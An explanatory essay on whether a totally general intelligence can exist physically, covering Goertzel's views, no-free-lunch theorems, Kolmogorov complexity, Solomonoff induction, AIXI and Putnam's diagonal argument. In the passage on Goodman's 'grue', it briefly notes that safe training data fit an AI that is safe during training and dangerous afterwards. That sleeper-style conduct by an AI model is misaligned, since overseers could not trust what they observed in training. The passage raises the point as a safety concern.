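# Whether a totally general intelligence is possible in the physical universe

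## The claim and what "totally general" can mean

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems in many different domains, rather than in just one, such as chess. It comes in degrees. A chess program has almost none, a dog has some and a person has much more. A mind at the top of this scale, if there is a top, would be a totally general intelligence, able to recognise any pattern in any world. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician and AI researcher who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), holds that no such mind can exist in the physical universe, and that humans fall far short of being one.

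The "general" in AGI means much less than total generality. Wang and Goertzel, introducing a collection on the foundations of the field, use it for a general-purpose capability that is not confined to a narrow set of problems and can carry over to fundamentally new areas. Goertzel's survey article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2014) describes the field's aim as intelligence comparable to human intelligence and perhaps eventually greater. A machine could meet both descriptions and still fall far short of total generality.

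### What Goertzel claims

Goertzel usually makes the point with two comparisons. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 3*, he said that people are very general compared with the AI systems then in commercial use, but very narrow compared with the ideal that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter worked out mathematically. His usual example is a maze in 275 dimensions, which a person would run badly. He repeated the comparison in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 072*, adding that people often fail even at working out what other people think and feel. Only the comparison with software depends on when it was made, since software changes.

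The argument that human intelligence is narrow goes back at least to *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter of the 2007 volume *Artificial General Intelligence*. In it, Pennachin and Goertzel observe that much of human intelligence serves situations that recurred during human evolution, such as social life, vision and the control of movement. For example, most people estimate probabilities poorly in the abstract but much better when the same task is presented as a familiar social situation. They write that human intelligence is general "in principle", but outside the areas it is specialized for, it has to rely on slow and cumbersome methods like mathematics and computer programming. Ordinary intelligence tests don't reveal this limitation. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) points out that they contain only tasks that humans can perform, because there would be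 no point in including the others.

The clearest written statement that physics rules out full generality is in a short 2017 conference paper, Goertzel and Monroe's *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*. They start from the premise that any system with finite resources will be better at some things than at others. They add that, if current physics is anywhere near right, every real system has finite resources, because quantum theory and special relativity, among other things, limit how much information can be processed in a given amount of space, time and energy. They conclude that "a totally generally intelligent system is a fiction (though perhaps a useful mathematical fiction)".

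That argument works only if "totally general" means something like "equally good at everything". A mind could be faster at recognising faces than at factoring large numbers and still eventually reach every answer. To show that some answers are out of reach, one must also show that some problems need more resources than any real system could ever have. Goertzel and Monroe do not argue for this, and they give no figure for the resources the universe could supply.

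Goertzel comes closer to that premise in other writings, where he discusses Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI. Pennachin and Goertzel say that AIXI may need infinite memory and an infinitely fast processor. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) calls AIXI uncomputable, meaning that no program can carry it out exactly, and says a cut-down version is computable in principle but completely infeasible in practice. So the popular form of the claim, that the ideal machine would need more computing power than the universe holds, is a fair reading of what he has written. A quantitative argument for it has to come from computer science and physics.

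None of this is an argument against building machines as intelligent as people. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) does make that argument, and holds that AGI is impossible. Goertzel and Pennachin, by contrast, call AGI "merely an engineering problem", though a very hard one, and Goertzel expects machines to go well past the human level. According to *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, an account of a podcast conversation with him, he regards that level as an arbitrary point on the scale, but grants that economists and sociologists have reason to care about it.

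### Programs, computability and patterns

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow step by step without judgement. A function is computable if some program produces its value for every input, given enough time and memory. Doubling a number is computable, and so is finding the nth digit of pi. Some well-defined functions are not computable. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

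Every program is a finite string of symbols, so one could in principle put all programs in a numbered list. Georg Cantor showed that no such list can contain every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. Nearly all infinite sequences therefore have no program that produces them.

Here, a world is whatever produces a learner's observations and responds to its actions. A world is computable if a program could take in everything the learner has done so far and return what the learner sees next, or the odds of each thing it might see. The world of chess is computable, and most scientists assume that the physical world is too, at least approximately.

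Program length, also called Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string or simulates a given world. Take two strings, each a million characters long, that begin like this:

```
01010101010101010101010101010101...
10110001110100100010111101100101...
```

A one-line program, "print 01 half a million times", produces a string of a million bits. For a string that records a million tosses of a fair coin, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than one that contains the entire string and prints it. This is because there are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter than n. Since each program outputs at most one string, fewer than one string in a thousand has enough pattern to be shortened by more than ten bits.

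A sequence can have a pattern and still look random. The first million binary digits of pi would look like coin tosses to almost anyone, but a program of a few lines can print them, so they have a pattern whether or not anyone recognises it. Much of the difficulty with "any pattern" arises because a pattern can exist without a mind being able to find it.

Program length also depends a little on the programming language. Changing the language changes the length by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator from one language to the other. This difference can matter a lot for a short string but hardly matters for one of a million characters. Goertzel and Monroe say that real intelligence works at the medium scale, where the choice of measure makes a difference, and that much of intelligence may lie in working out which language to describe reality in.

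Patterns are central to how Goertzel thinks about minds generally. Goertzel (2006), in *The Hidden Pattern*, holds that mind and world are themselves nothing but pattern, and in the 2021 review he describes a mind as a system for recognising patterns in itself and in the world. His formal definition treats a pattern as a simpler representation of something. Let y be the thing, and let σ measure how much it takes to describe something, for instance its length in some language. A pair (f, x) is a pattern in y if two conditions hold:

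- f * x = y, meaning that combining f with x produces y;
- σ(f) + σ(x) < σ(y), meaning that the two parts together take less describing than the whole.

In the first string above, x is "01" and f is "repeat half a million times". Together they take 29 characters, against a million for the string written out. Goertzel's later version of the definition also gives each pattern an intensity, the share of the description that it saves. If we ignore the small amount that combining the parts adds, the intensity here is (1,000,000 − 29) / 1,000,000, or about 0.99997. For nearly every record of coin tosses, no pair has an intensity meaningfully above zero. The later version also explicitly depends on a measure of simplicity and a context, so something can be a pattern for one observer but not for another who starts out with a different language.

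### Measuring generality

The "mathematical ideal" in Goertzel's comparison has a precise meaning. Speaking in Digital Disruption's *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, he described general intelligence in the abstract as the ability to achieve arbitrary computable goals in arbitrary computable environments. By that standard, he said, humans have not got very far: nobody can prove a randomly generated theorem 10,000 characters long. Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, turned the idea into a number in 2007. They call it universal intelligence. Using m for a world, it is

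Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(m)) × V(π, m), summed over all computable worlds m.

The symbols stand for the following.

- π is the agent, treated purely as a rule that takes in everything that has happened so far and gives the next action (or the odds of each action).
- m is a world, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. Legg and Hutter admit only computable worlds whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
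- V(π, m) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that world, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(m) is the world's program length.
- 2^(−K(m)) is the weight the world gets, and it halves with every extra bit of program length.
- Υ(π), the agent's universal intelligence, is the weighted total.

A world that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of 1/1,048,576. Doing well in the simpler world counts 1,024 times as much. The weighting is a form of Occam's razor, in which a learner should consider simple worlds more likely without ruling out complicated ones.

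Even the best possible agent on Legg and Hutter's measure will fail in some worlds. Two worlds might differ only in the first move, with one giving all its reward for pressing the left button and the other for pressing the right. No agent can count on getting the reward in both, because it must choose before seeing anything that distinguishes them. The best agent on this measure is the one that does best across all worlds taken together.

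The weights add up to a finite total, so some finite set of worlds carries almost all of it. An agent that did as well as possible in those worlds could fail in all of the infinitely many others and lose very little of its score. A very high score is therefore a much weaker achievement than recognising any pattern in any world.

The formula also leaves out the resources the agent uses to think. Pennachin and Goertzel proposed the term "efficient intelligence" for the ability to achieve intelligence with severely limited resources. In their example, a program that scores 500 on an imaginary computer IQ test while running on 5,000 machines has more intelligence, but less efficient intelligence, than a program that scores 100 on one machine. The AI researcher Pei Wang goes further by making work with insufficient knowledge and resources part of the definition of intelligence. By his definition,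 Hutter's ideal agent is not intelligent at all. Pennachin and Goertzel find this unintuitive because the agent can solve any problem at least as well as any finite system.

Goertzel's *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (2010) introduces "pragmatic general intelligence", which keeps the general form of Legg and Hutter's sum but with weights on worlds and goals chosen to suit the agent's actual circumstances. An "efficient" version divides by the computation used. The 2021 review adds "intellectual breadth", which measures how evenly an agent's competence is spread across contexts (the entropy of that spread). Breadth is largely independent of how capable the agent is, since two agents could get the same total score, one by excelling in a handful of contexts and the other by being passable in thousands.

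On this approach, how general a mind is depends on the choice of weights. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, already defined general intelligence relative to an assumed measure of how simple goals and environments are. Humans can correctly be called very general if the weights are based on what people encounter in daily life, and specialists if the weights are based on program length.

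### Four readings of "any pattern in any world"

"Totally general" leaves open which worlds count and what resources the mind has. The phrase can be read in at least four ways, and an argument against one reading may not apply to another.

1. **Beating chance in every logically possible world.** Nothing restricts the worlds, so they need not follow any program. One of them shows the learner a light that comes on or stays off each second according to no rule whatever. Another watches what the learner predicts and then does the opposite. A totally general mind, on this reading, would have to predict better than a guesser in both.

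2. **Learning every computable pattern with unlimited time and memory.** Some program must lie behind the data, but the learner may think for as long as it likes and store as much as it likes. Someone might feed it the digits of pi from the billionth place onwards, without saying what they are, and wait for it to catch on.

3. **Learning every computable pattern with the resources of this universe.** The patterns are the same, and now the learner has to pay for its thinking in matter, energy and time. Suppose a short program scrambles a simple message with a secret key of 1,000 bits. The pattern has a brief description, but a learner with no better method than trying every key would face 2^1000 of them, a number with 302 digits.

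4. **Finding every pattern in this universe that some physically possible mind could find.** This reading drops invented worlds and asks only about the actual one. There may be a regularity in the neutrinos that pass through the Earth which no human will ever notice, but which a mind with better detectors and a larger memory would see at once. A totally general mind would find that regularity, and every other one that any physically possible mind could find.

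The fourth reading invites a logical error. For every findable pattern, there may well be some possible mind that would find it, but it doesn't follow that one mind could find them all, just as every lock having a key doesn't mean that one key opens every lock.

Goertzel's mathematical ideal fits the second reading, since it concerns computable goals in computable worlds, with no limit on resources. His statement that total generality is a fiction fits the third, because he bases it on physical limits. Neither has much bearing on the first, which includes worlds that no program could produce, or on the fourth, where a mind only has to match what other physical minds could do. People who disagree about whether human intelligence is general, as the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have done in public, may partly be answering different questions.

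The second and third readings also assume that only computable patterns are worth asking about. Pennachin and Goertzel acknowledge that applying Hutter's results to the physical universe, even in principle, depends on the Church–Turing thesis, roughly the view that a program can work out anything a definite procedure can. The physicist Roger Penrose thinks that true general intelligence depends on physical processes that no program can reproduce. Pennachin and Goertzel very strongly doubt this but admit that the mathematics cannot rule it out. If Penrose were right, this universe might contain patterns that a learner of every computable pattern would miss, and the fourth reading would require something that the second does not. Whether a totally general intelligence is possible depends on which of the four readings one has in mind.

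## Why no learner can do well in every possible world

On the first reading, a totally general mind would predict better than a guesser in every logically possible world. The no-free-lunch theorems rule this out for any learner, however much time and memory it has. They show that if all possible functions are weighted equally, every learner does only as well on average as random guessing on data it has not seen.

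Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give a small example in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. Someone eats a bowl of oatmeal on three mornings and predicts each time, from the earlier bowls alone, whether it will be tasty. The three bowls can turn out in eight ways. Any prediction method will be right on all three mornings in one case, on two mornings in three cases, on one morning in three cases, and on no morning in one case. That makes 12 correct predictions out of 24, which is what tossing a coin would give on average. Always expecting more of the same and always expecting a change both get this score.

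### The proof by counting

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove the general result in a few lines. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible answers to each. A function assigns one answer to every input, so there are k^n functions. The learner has seen the answers to m inputs and must predict the answer to a new one.

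1. The m answers it has seen are settled. Each of the other n − m inputs could still have any of the k answers, so k^(n−m) functions fit the data.
2. Pick one unseen input and fix its answer. That leaves n − m − 1 inputs open, so k^(n−m−1) of the functions that fit the data have this answer.
3. The number is the same whichever answer we fix. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right in exactly one out of every k functions that fit.

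The proof makes no mention of how the learner arrives at its prediction, so it covers every method there could be.

In the paper's worked example, n and k are both 19, and the inputs and answers are the numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict what 0 goes to. About 288 quintillion functions (19^16) fit these examples, and each of the 19 possible answers is correct in about 15 quintillion (19^15) of them.

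Most people would answer 0, because they would guess the function f1(x) = x. The function f2(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), where the arithmetic wraps around at 19 as a clock's does at 12, also fits the data perfectly, because the product is zero at each of the three observed inputs. But f2 sends 0 to 9.

Both f1 and f2 belong to small families of functions. There are 361 functions of the form ax + b here, which include f1, and 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which include f2, compared with 130,321 cubics. According to learning theory, a rule from a small family is less likely to fit the data by luck, but that is no reason to prefer f1 as the simpler rule, because the two families are the same size. The second family looks more contrived, but nothing in the counting makes it so. A learner will do well if it sticks to whichever family contains the true function. Preferring low powers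 of x is not a safe general rule either. It works terribly for the function that sends everything below 10 to 0 and everything else to 10, even though that function is very easy to describe.

A learner's inductive bias is a preference like this that it has before it sees the data. A learner with no inductive bias would have to treat all the functions as equally likely. It would give each answer for 0 a probability of 1/19 after three observations, and it still would after seeing all 18 other values.

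The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point in the 1950s with the invented word "grue", which applies, roughly, to things that are green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald anyone has examined fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green". Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to AI safety. If developers train a system only on safe responses, the training data fit "be safe during training and dangerous afterwards" as well as they fit "be safe".

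### Why experience and evolution cannot supply the bias

Preferring simple rules because they have worked before is circular, since it uses past success to justify relying on past success. David Hume recognized this problem in the eighteenth century, and Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes his own theorems as a formal elaboration of worries that go back to Hume. He published the first, for learning, in 1996. A year later, he and William Macready published a version for search, where the task is to find the best point of an unknown function by sampling it.

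Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the counting argument also applies to learning how to learn. Suppose a learner faces N problems in a row, each of which eventually reveals its whole function. If every possible function has a serial number, the record of which function appeared in which problem is itself a function, from problem numbers to serial numbers, so the first proof applies to it. After m problems, each of the k^n possible functions for the next problem occurs in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of the ways the series could continue. Even if the first thousand problems all had simple functions, each of the 19^19 functions in the example would occur next in equally many continuations.

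Wolpert illustrates this with two professors who design search methods. Professor Smith's methods have beaten Professor Jones's most of the time so far, but there are as many possible worlds in which Jones's methods do better from now on as worlds in which Smith's do. Using another procedure to choose between methods doesn't solve the problem. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues this for decisions about how to set up a problem, since someone also has to choose the procedure for judging whether a set-up is adequate.

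The earliest microbes can hardly have known much, yet their descendants learn very well. Ebtekar and colleagues use a toy model to test whether evolution could be the source of this ability. In an infinite population, each creature is born with one fixed function from the 19 inputs to the 19 answers. Every day brings one input, and only the creatures whose answer equals the input survive. After days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor gets those three right. On the fourth day the input is 0, which is new. If the first generation contained all functions in equal proportions, only one creature in 19 survives that day, the same fraction as on the first, because selection has removed the creatures that were wrong about 4, 8 and 11 without making the rest any more likely to be right about 0.

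They argue that real life started from an uneven mix. Molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing machines, so functions that a simple circuit can compute, such as "return the same number", turn up more often than others. This head start came from chemistry, and evolution can build on it but cannot create it. Our reason for expecting chemistry to work tomorrow as it did yesterday is itself another induction.

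### How much follows

The counting rules out the first reading. If a learner beat chance in every possible world, its average over all of them would also beat chance, but that average is exactly chance. The equal weights are only a way of counting, so the argument does not assume that the worlds are equally likely.

This is a minor defeat, though, because nearly all the functions in the count have no pattern to learn. In the 19-value example, writing out the 16 missing answers takes about 68 bits. As with strings of coin tosses, fewer than one in a thousand of the 288 quintillion functions has a description shorter than 58 bits, in whatever language one chooses. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this for classifiers, programs that assign labels to things. If the labels are random,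 almost certainly no classifier can encode them in many fewer bits than guessing would take, beyond the number of bits in its own program. A program of 1,000 bits could save little more than 1,000 bits on a million labels, and it could do that by storing some of the answers.

So a learner that fails on these functions has not missed a pattern. Even a mind that recognised every pattern would do no better than chance at predicting a light that comes on at random. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, consider such problems no more interesting than predicting coin tosses.

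In the 1990s Wolpert drew a stronger conclusion, that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. This conclusion depends on weighting all possible worlds equally, which is hard to defend. Lattimore and Hutter point out that under equal weighting, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier critics who observed that equal weighting defines a universe in which learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all learners are equally good there.

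Wolpert replies that he never advocated equal weighting and uses it only as a tool. He also proves that averaging over all possible weightings of the worlds gives the same tie, and concludes that anyone who relies on an uneven weighting has to argue for it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this second average is evenly weighted too, so the same objection applies to it, and that Wolpert is the one who has to give a justification. On their view, he has shown that logic alone gives no reason to prefer one learner over another, but not that learners are equally good in any world we have reason to think we live in.

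A weaker theorem, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept, does not need the weighting. Under this theorem, every method that works from data alone does badly in some world where another such method does well. No method is universal, but some can still be better than others. Gordon Belot, in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), proved results of this kind for computable learners. In each of the settings he considered, for every learner there is another that succeeds in all the same worlds and in some others, so no learner is the most general.

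### What a learner can still guarantee

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz responds to the theorems by setting a lower aim. We can try to ensure that our predictions are not much worse than those of any method accessible to us, even though we cannot ensure that they will be good. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that "always predict 1" is accessible because it is simple, and a standard piece of software is accessible because someone has already built it. A method with next year's sports results written into it is not accessible, so doing worse than it is not a failure. Accessibility also distinguishes f1 from f2. A short program can settle on f1 after the first observation, while a program that singled out f2 before seeing all three would need equivalent information built in.

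A guarantee of this kind can be very tight if the learner states odds. Suppose it receives a penalty of 1 bit whenever it gave a probability of 1/2 to what happened, 2 bits for 1/4, and so on. Suppose also that it combines 1,000 methods, giving them equal weight at the start and shifting weight towards those that predict well. By a bound in Ebtekar and colleagues' paper, its total penalty on any data exceeds that of the best method by at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. This is consistent with the counting argument, because all 1,000 methods do badly in a patternless world. The guarantee depends on the learner being able to hedge. If it has to commit to a single answer each time, there is a possible world in which it is wrong every time, while one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" would be right at least half the time.

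Sterkenburg and Grünwald instead separate the method from the bias. Many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model, which here means a set of candidate rules that the user supplies. The simplest of these methods picks the candidate with the fewest errors on the data. With F candidates and n examples that come independently from one source, its expected error rate is within √(log F / 2n) of the best candidate's. For a million candidates and 10,000 examples, that is about 2.6 percentage points. A method that picks the candidate with the most errors is within the same margin of the worst candidate's error rate. So, given the model, there is good reason to prefer the first method. But even the best candidate may be poor, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that justifying the choice of model leads back to Hume's problem.

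Wolpert thinks guarantees like this one prove less than they seem to. He imagines one scientist who chooses the method that best predicts data held back for testing, and another who chooses the method that predicts them worst. Averaged over all functions, the two scientists do equally well. The disagreement is about what to hold fixed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald fix the world and assume the examples are drawn at random, so the pattern is unlikely to reverse exactly where the examples stop. Wolpert fixes the examples, on the grounds that they are what the learner knows, and counts the worlds that fit them. The pattern reverses at that point in as many of those worlds as it continues in.

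### Why the theorem does not reach the second reading

The theorems don't imply that general intelligence is futile if "general" means competent over all computable worlds. Still, Lattimore and Hutter note that people often cite them to show that no general-purpose algorithm exists, and Goldfeder and co-authors have recently used them to argue for specialised AI. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter even say the theorems imply that general intelligence is "essentially futile", though they reject that conclusion as contrary to experience.

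The second reading asks only that a learner eventually learn any pattern a program can produce. In the 19-value world it must, since after 16 more observations it will have seen everything. The theorem limits what a learner can know beforehand. For worlds that go on forever, Sterkenburg and Grünwald report Schurz's point that an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s picked with equal weighting has zero probability of being computable. A learner that predicted every computable sequence perfectly would therefore have the same average as one that failed on all of them.

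Averaging equally over the computable worlds alone can't repair the argument either, because there are infinitely many of them and equal weights can't add up to 1. Any equal weight above zero gives an infinite total, and a weight of zero gives a total of zero. Every weighting therefore has to favour some computable worlds over others, and learners can then differ in their average performance. Lattimore and Hutter used weights that fall with program length, as Solomonoff induction does, and proved that some learner then beats chance on average, though the margin may be small. Wolpert calls this "completely consistent" with his theorems, because the weights are an assumption. He is right, but the second reading already assumes that some program generates the data.

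The contrarian world is a more serious objection to the second reading. If the learner is a program, a slightly longer program can run it and then do the opposite of what it predicts. Every computable learner therefore fails in some computable world where another learner would predict perfectly. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published a proof along these lines in 1963, and it involves no averaging.

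## The ideal learner of all computable patterns, and why no computer can run it

The contrarian world defeats every learner that is a program. In 1964, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a learner that escapes this defeat because no program can carry it out. His method, Solomonoff induction, would learn any computable pattern, with a limit on its total error. Hutter's agent AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with planning.

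### Letting every program vote

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. In its simplest form it has four steps.

1. List every program that might be producing the sequence.
2. Give each program a starting weight of 2^(−L), where L is its length in bits.
3. Drop every program whose output disagrees with the data.
4. Predict the next bit by a vote in which each remaining program counts in proportion to its weight.

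The weights are less arbitrary than they look, because each is the chance of producing a program by tossing coins. A computer that reads its program from a series of coin tosses will read any particular 10-bit program with a probability of 1/1,024, or 2^(−10). Solomonoff induction assigns a sequence the probability that such a computer will print it. As long as no program is the beginning of another, the weights can't add up to more than 1.

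Suppose there were only four programs, with the made-up lengths below. The weights are in units of 1/16,384.

| Program | Length | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 for ever | 6 bits | 256 | 00000000... |
| Repeat 01 for ever | 10 bits | 16 | 01010101... |
| Repeat 010 for ever | 11 bits | 8 | 01001001... |
| Print 010101, then 1 for ever | 14 bits | 1 | 01010111... |

Suppose the true sequence is 01010101... All four programs print 0 first. For the second bit, the learner gives 0 a probability of 256/281, or 91%, because the shortest program has most of the weight. The bit is 1, so that program is ruled out. The third program predicts wrongly at the fourth bit, where the learner gives the correct answer a probability of 17/25, or 68%. By the seventh bit only two programs are left, and the learner gives the correct answer a probability of 16/17, or 94%. That bit rules out one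 of the two, and the learner then predicts every later bit correctly and with certainty.

Many worlds involve chance, so the full method also includes programs that assign probabilities to what happens next. The method multiplies each program's weight by the probability it gave to what actually happened, so an unlikely event lowers a program's weight without eliminating it. If one program gave the event a probability of 90% and another gave it 10%, the ratio of the first program's weight to the second's increases by a factor of nine.

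### What the mistakes can cost

The previous section described a penalty of 1 bit for giving a probability of 1/2 to what happened, 2 bits for 1/4, and so on. In the example with four programs, the learner's penalty is about 3.5 bits at the second step, 0.6 at the fourth and 0.1 at the seventh. The total is 4.1 bits, with no further penalties after that.

The general bound takes only a few lines to prove. Let x be the data so far, ν(x) the probability that one particular program gives to all of x, w that program's starting weight, and ξ(x) the probability that the weighted mixture gives to x.

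- ξ(x) is the sum of weight times probability over all programs. No term in the sum is negative, so ξ(x) ≥ w × ν(x).
- A predictor's total penalty is the logarithm of 1 over the probability it gave to x, because the probabilities of the separate bits multiply and logarithms turn products into sums.
- Taking logarithms of the first line gives log₂ 1/ξ(x) ≤ log₂ 1/ν(x) + log₂ 1/w.

The learner's total penalty therefore exceeds the program's by at most log₂ 1/w, which equals the program's length L. In the example, this limit was 10 bits and the actual excess was 4.1 bits.

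If a 1,000-bit program predicts a world perfectly, the learner's penalties in that world add up to at most about 1,000 bits over all time, plus a constant that depends on the programming language. The program's starting weight is tiny, with 301 zeros after the decimal point, but the limit depends on the weight's logarithm, which amounts to only 1,000 bits. The learner incurs a penalty of at least 1 bit each time it gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen only about 1,000 times. For a predictor that always gave two possible answers equal probability, the penalties would add up to a million bits in the first million steps.

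The learner would also learn to predict the digits of pi from the billionth place onwards. A program that starts there needs about 30 bits to store the number one billion, but is otherwise hardly longer than one that starts at the beginning. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that in worlds that involve chance, the learner's odds converge on the true odds with probability 1 if some program can compute the true odds.

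The bound doesn't limit when the mistakes will come. A short program can print a billion 0s and then switch to 1s, and the learner will confidently predict another 0 at the switch. The bound also doesn't help much if the learner's lifetime is short. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that if the shortest program for a sequence is longer than the learner's lifetime in steps, the learner might be wrong at every step. A learner with a lifetime of 900 steps in the 1,000-bit world would have no guarantee of making even one correct prediction.

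### Adding planning

Unlike a predictor, an agent affects what it sees next through its actions. AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, therefore applies the weights to worlds that respond to actions. At each step, it calculates the reward that every possible plan would bring in each world that still fits the data, averages those rewards using the worlds' weights, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest average. A plan can specify different actions depending on what happens along the way.

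Suppose a machine has two levers. The left one always gives half a point. The right one gives a full point every time in world A and nothing in world B, and AIXI assigns weights of 1/3 to A and 2/3 to B. With one pull left, AIXI chooses the left lever, because the right one gives only 1/3 of a point on average. With ten pulls left, it tries the right lever first. If it is in world A, it will collect 10 points, and otherwise it can switch and collect 4.5, for an average of 6.3. Pulling the left lever every time would give only 5. AIXI experiments when the plan's expected reward justifies it, without needing a separate instruction to do so.

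AIXI gets the highest possible score for universal intelligence almost by definition, because it chooses its actions to maximize Legg and Hutter's weighted sum.

### The halting problem

No computer can carry out step 3, dropping the programs that disagree with the data. Suppose the data are 0101, and some program has printed 010 and is still calculating. It might print a 1 in a moment, or after a trillion years, or never. Turing's theorem means that no procedure can settle every such case, so the vote is never final.

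A time limit can cut off programs that would eventually finish, because even tiny programs can run for an extremely long time before they stop. Ebtekar and colleagues give the example of very simple machines that read and write two symbols. With five internal states, the slowest machine that eventually stops takes 47,176,870 steps. With six, one takes so many steps that the number of atoms in the universe is negligible by comparison. As programs get longer, the longest running time among those that finish grows faster than any function a program can compute, so no computable time limit is long enough for programs of every length.

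A computer can approximate the vote by running all programs side by side and giving the short ones a larger share of its time. As more programs print the data, its estimate of the data's probability can only rise. But a prediction is a ratio of two such estimates, so it can move either way. After a week, the computer might put the chance of a 0 at 90%. Then a slow program ten bits shorter than its rivals prints the data followed by a 1. This program has 1,024 times the weight of any one rival, so the prediction may flip. The estimates converge, but nobody can tell how close a given estimate is to its final value.

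### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam's proof rules out other methods too. He was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to build a formal logic of induction. Putnam held that any such method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable, and he proved that no method can do both.

The proof takes any computable predictor and builds a sequence on which that predictor fails. Given the bits so far, the predictor assigns a probability to each possible next bit. The sequence continues with the less likely bit, or with 0 if the two are equally likely.

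A predictor can use a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After seeing n bits, of which k were 1s, it gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next bit is 1.

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 2/4 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 3/6 | 0 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 |

A child could continue the sequence 010101..., repeated forever, but Laplace's rule never captures the pattern because it uses only the count of 1s, not their order.

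That is easy to repair. The new predictor follows Laplace's rule unless the last four bits alternate, in which case it gives 90% to a further alternation. The construction starts with 0101 as before. The new predictor now gives 90% to a 0, so the next bit is 1. Continuing in this way produces the block 010110 repeated forever, a pattern the new predictor never learns. Any further repair that leaves the predictor a program will also leave some sequence on which it fails.

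The sequence is always computable, because a program can produce it by running the predictor and picking the less likely bit. The predictor incurs a penalty of at least 1 bit at every step, so its total penalty grows without limit, while the program that prints the sequence incurs none. Ebtekar and colleagues note that adding that program to the predictor's list of candidates doesn't help, because that creates a new predictor with a new contrarian. The contrarian takes about as long to run as the predictor it is designed to beat.

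Solomonoff induction avoids this problem only because no program can compute its predictions. There is still a sequence that contradicts every prediction it makes, but that sequence isn't computable, so the second reading doesn't require a general intelligence to learn it.

Leonid Levin, who made Solomonoff's idea rigorous around 1970, came close to solving the problem. He included programs that may stop printing, which allows a program to approximate the probability of any string from below, with estimates that never decrease. Sterkenburg proves that the learner's predictions cannot be approximated this way. If they could, a program could print 1s until it found that the learner gave more than 50% probability to another 1, then print a 0 and start again. It would always find such a point, because a sequence that ends in 1s forever is computable, and the learner has to learn it. The result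 would be a computable sequence that the learner predicts wrongly infinitely often.

Someone using the approximations would have to decide when to stop calculating and make a prediction. If a program can make that decision, the whole method can be written as a program, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, no computer can carry out the method.

### How complex a powerful predictor must be

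A program that can't learn every computable sequence might still learn all the reasonably simple ones. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, worked out what such a program would need. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if all its predictions are right from some point on, and he allows it unlimited time, memory and data.

His main theorem follows from Putnam's construction. A predictor's contrarian sequence can be generated by a program only slightly longer than the predictor. If a predictor learns every sequence that has a program of up to n bits, its contrarian sequence can't be one of them, so it needs a program longer than n bits. The predictor must therefore be at least about n bits long.

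The limit applies to learning *all* the sequences up to a given complexity, but a very short predictor can learn some extremely complex ones. For example, "Always predict 0" will learn any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, even if a million random bits come first.

Legg also showed that a predictor need not be much longer than n bits. The predictor has one number built in: h, the number of programs of up to n bits that never stop printing. To predict the next bit, it runs all the programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have printed far enough, then copies the next bit from the first one that agrees with the data so far. After enough steps, only the h programs that never stop will have printed far enough, and one of them is correct. For n = 1,000, the predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant.

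That is roughly the length of a short sentence, so size is hardly an obstacle. But h amounts to the answer to the halting problem for every program of up to n bits, so no general method can work it out. The predictor can't learn it by watching the sequence either.

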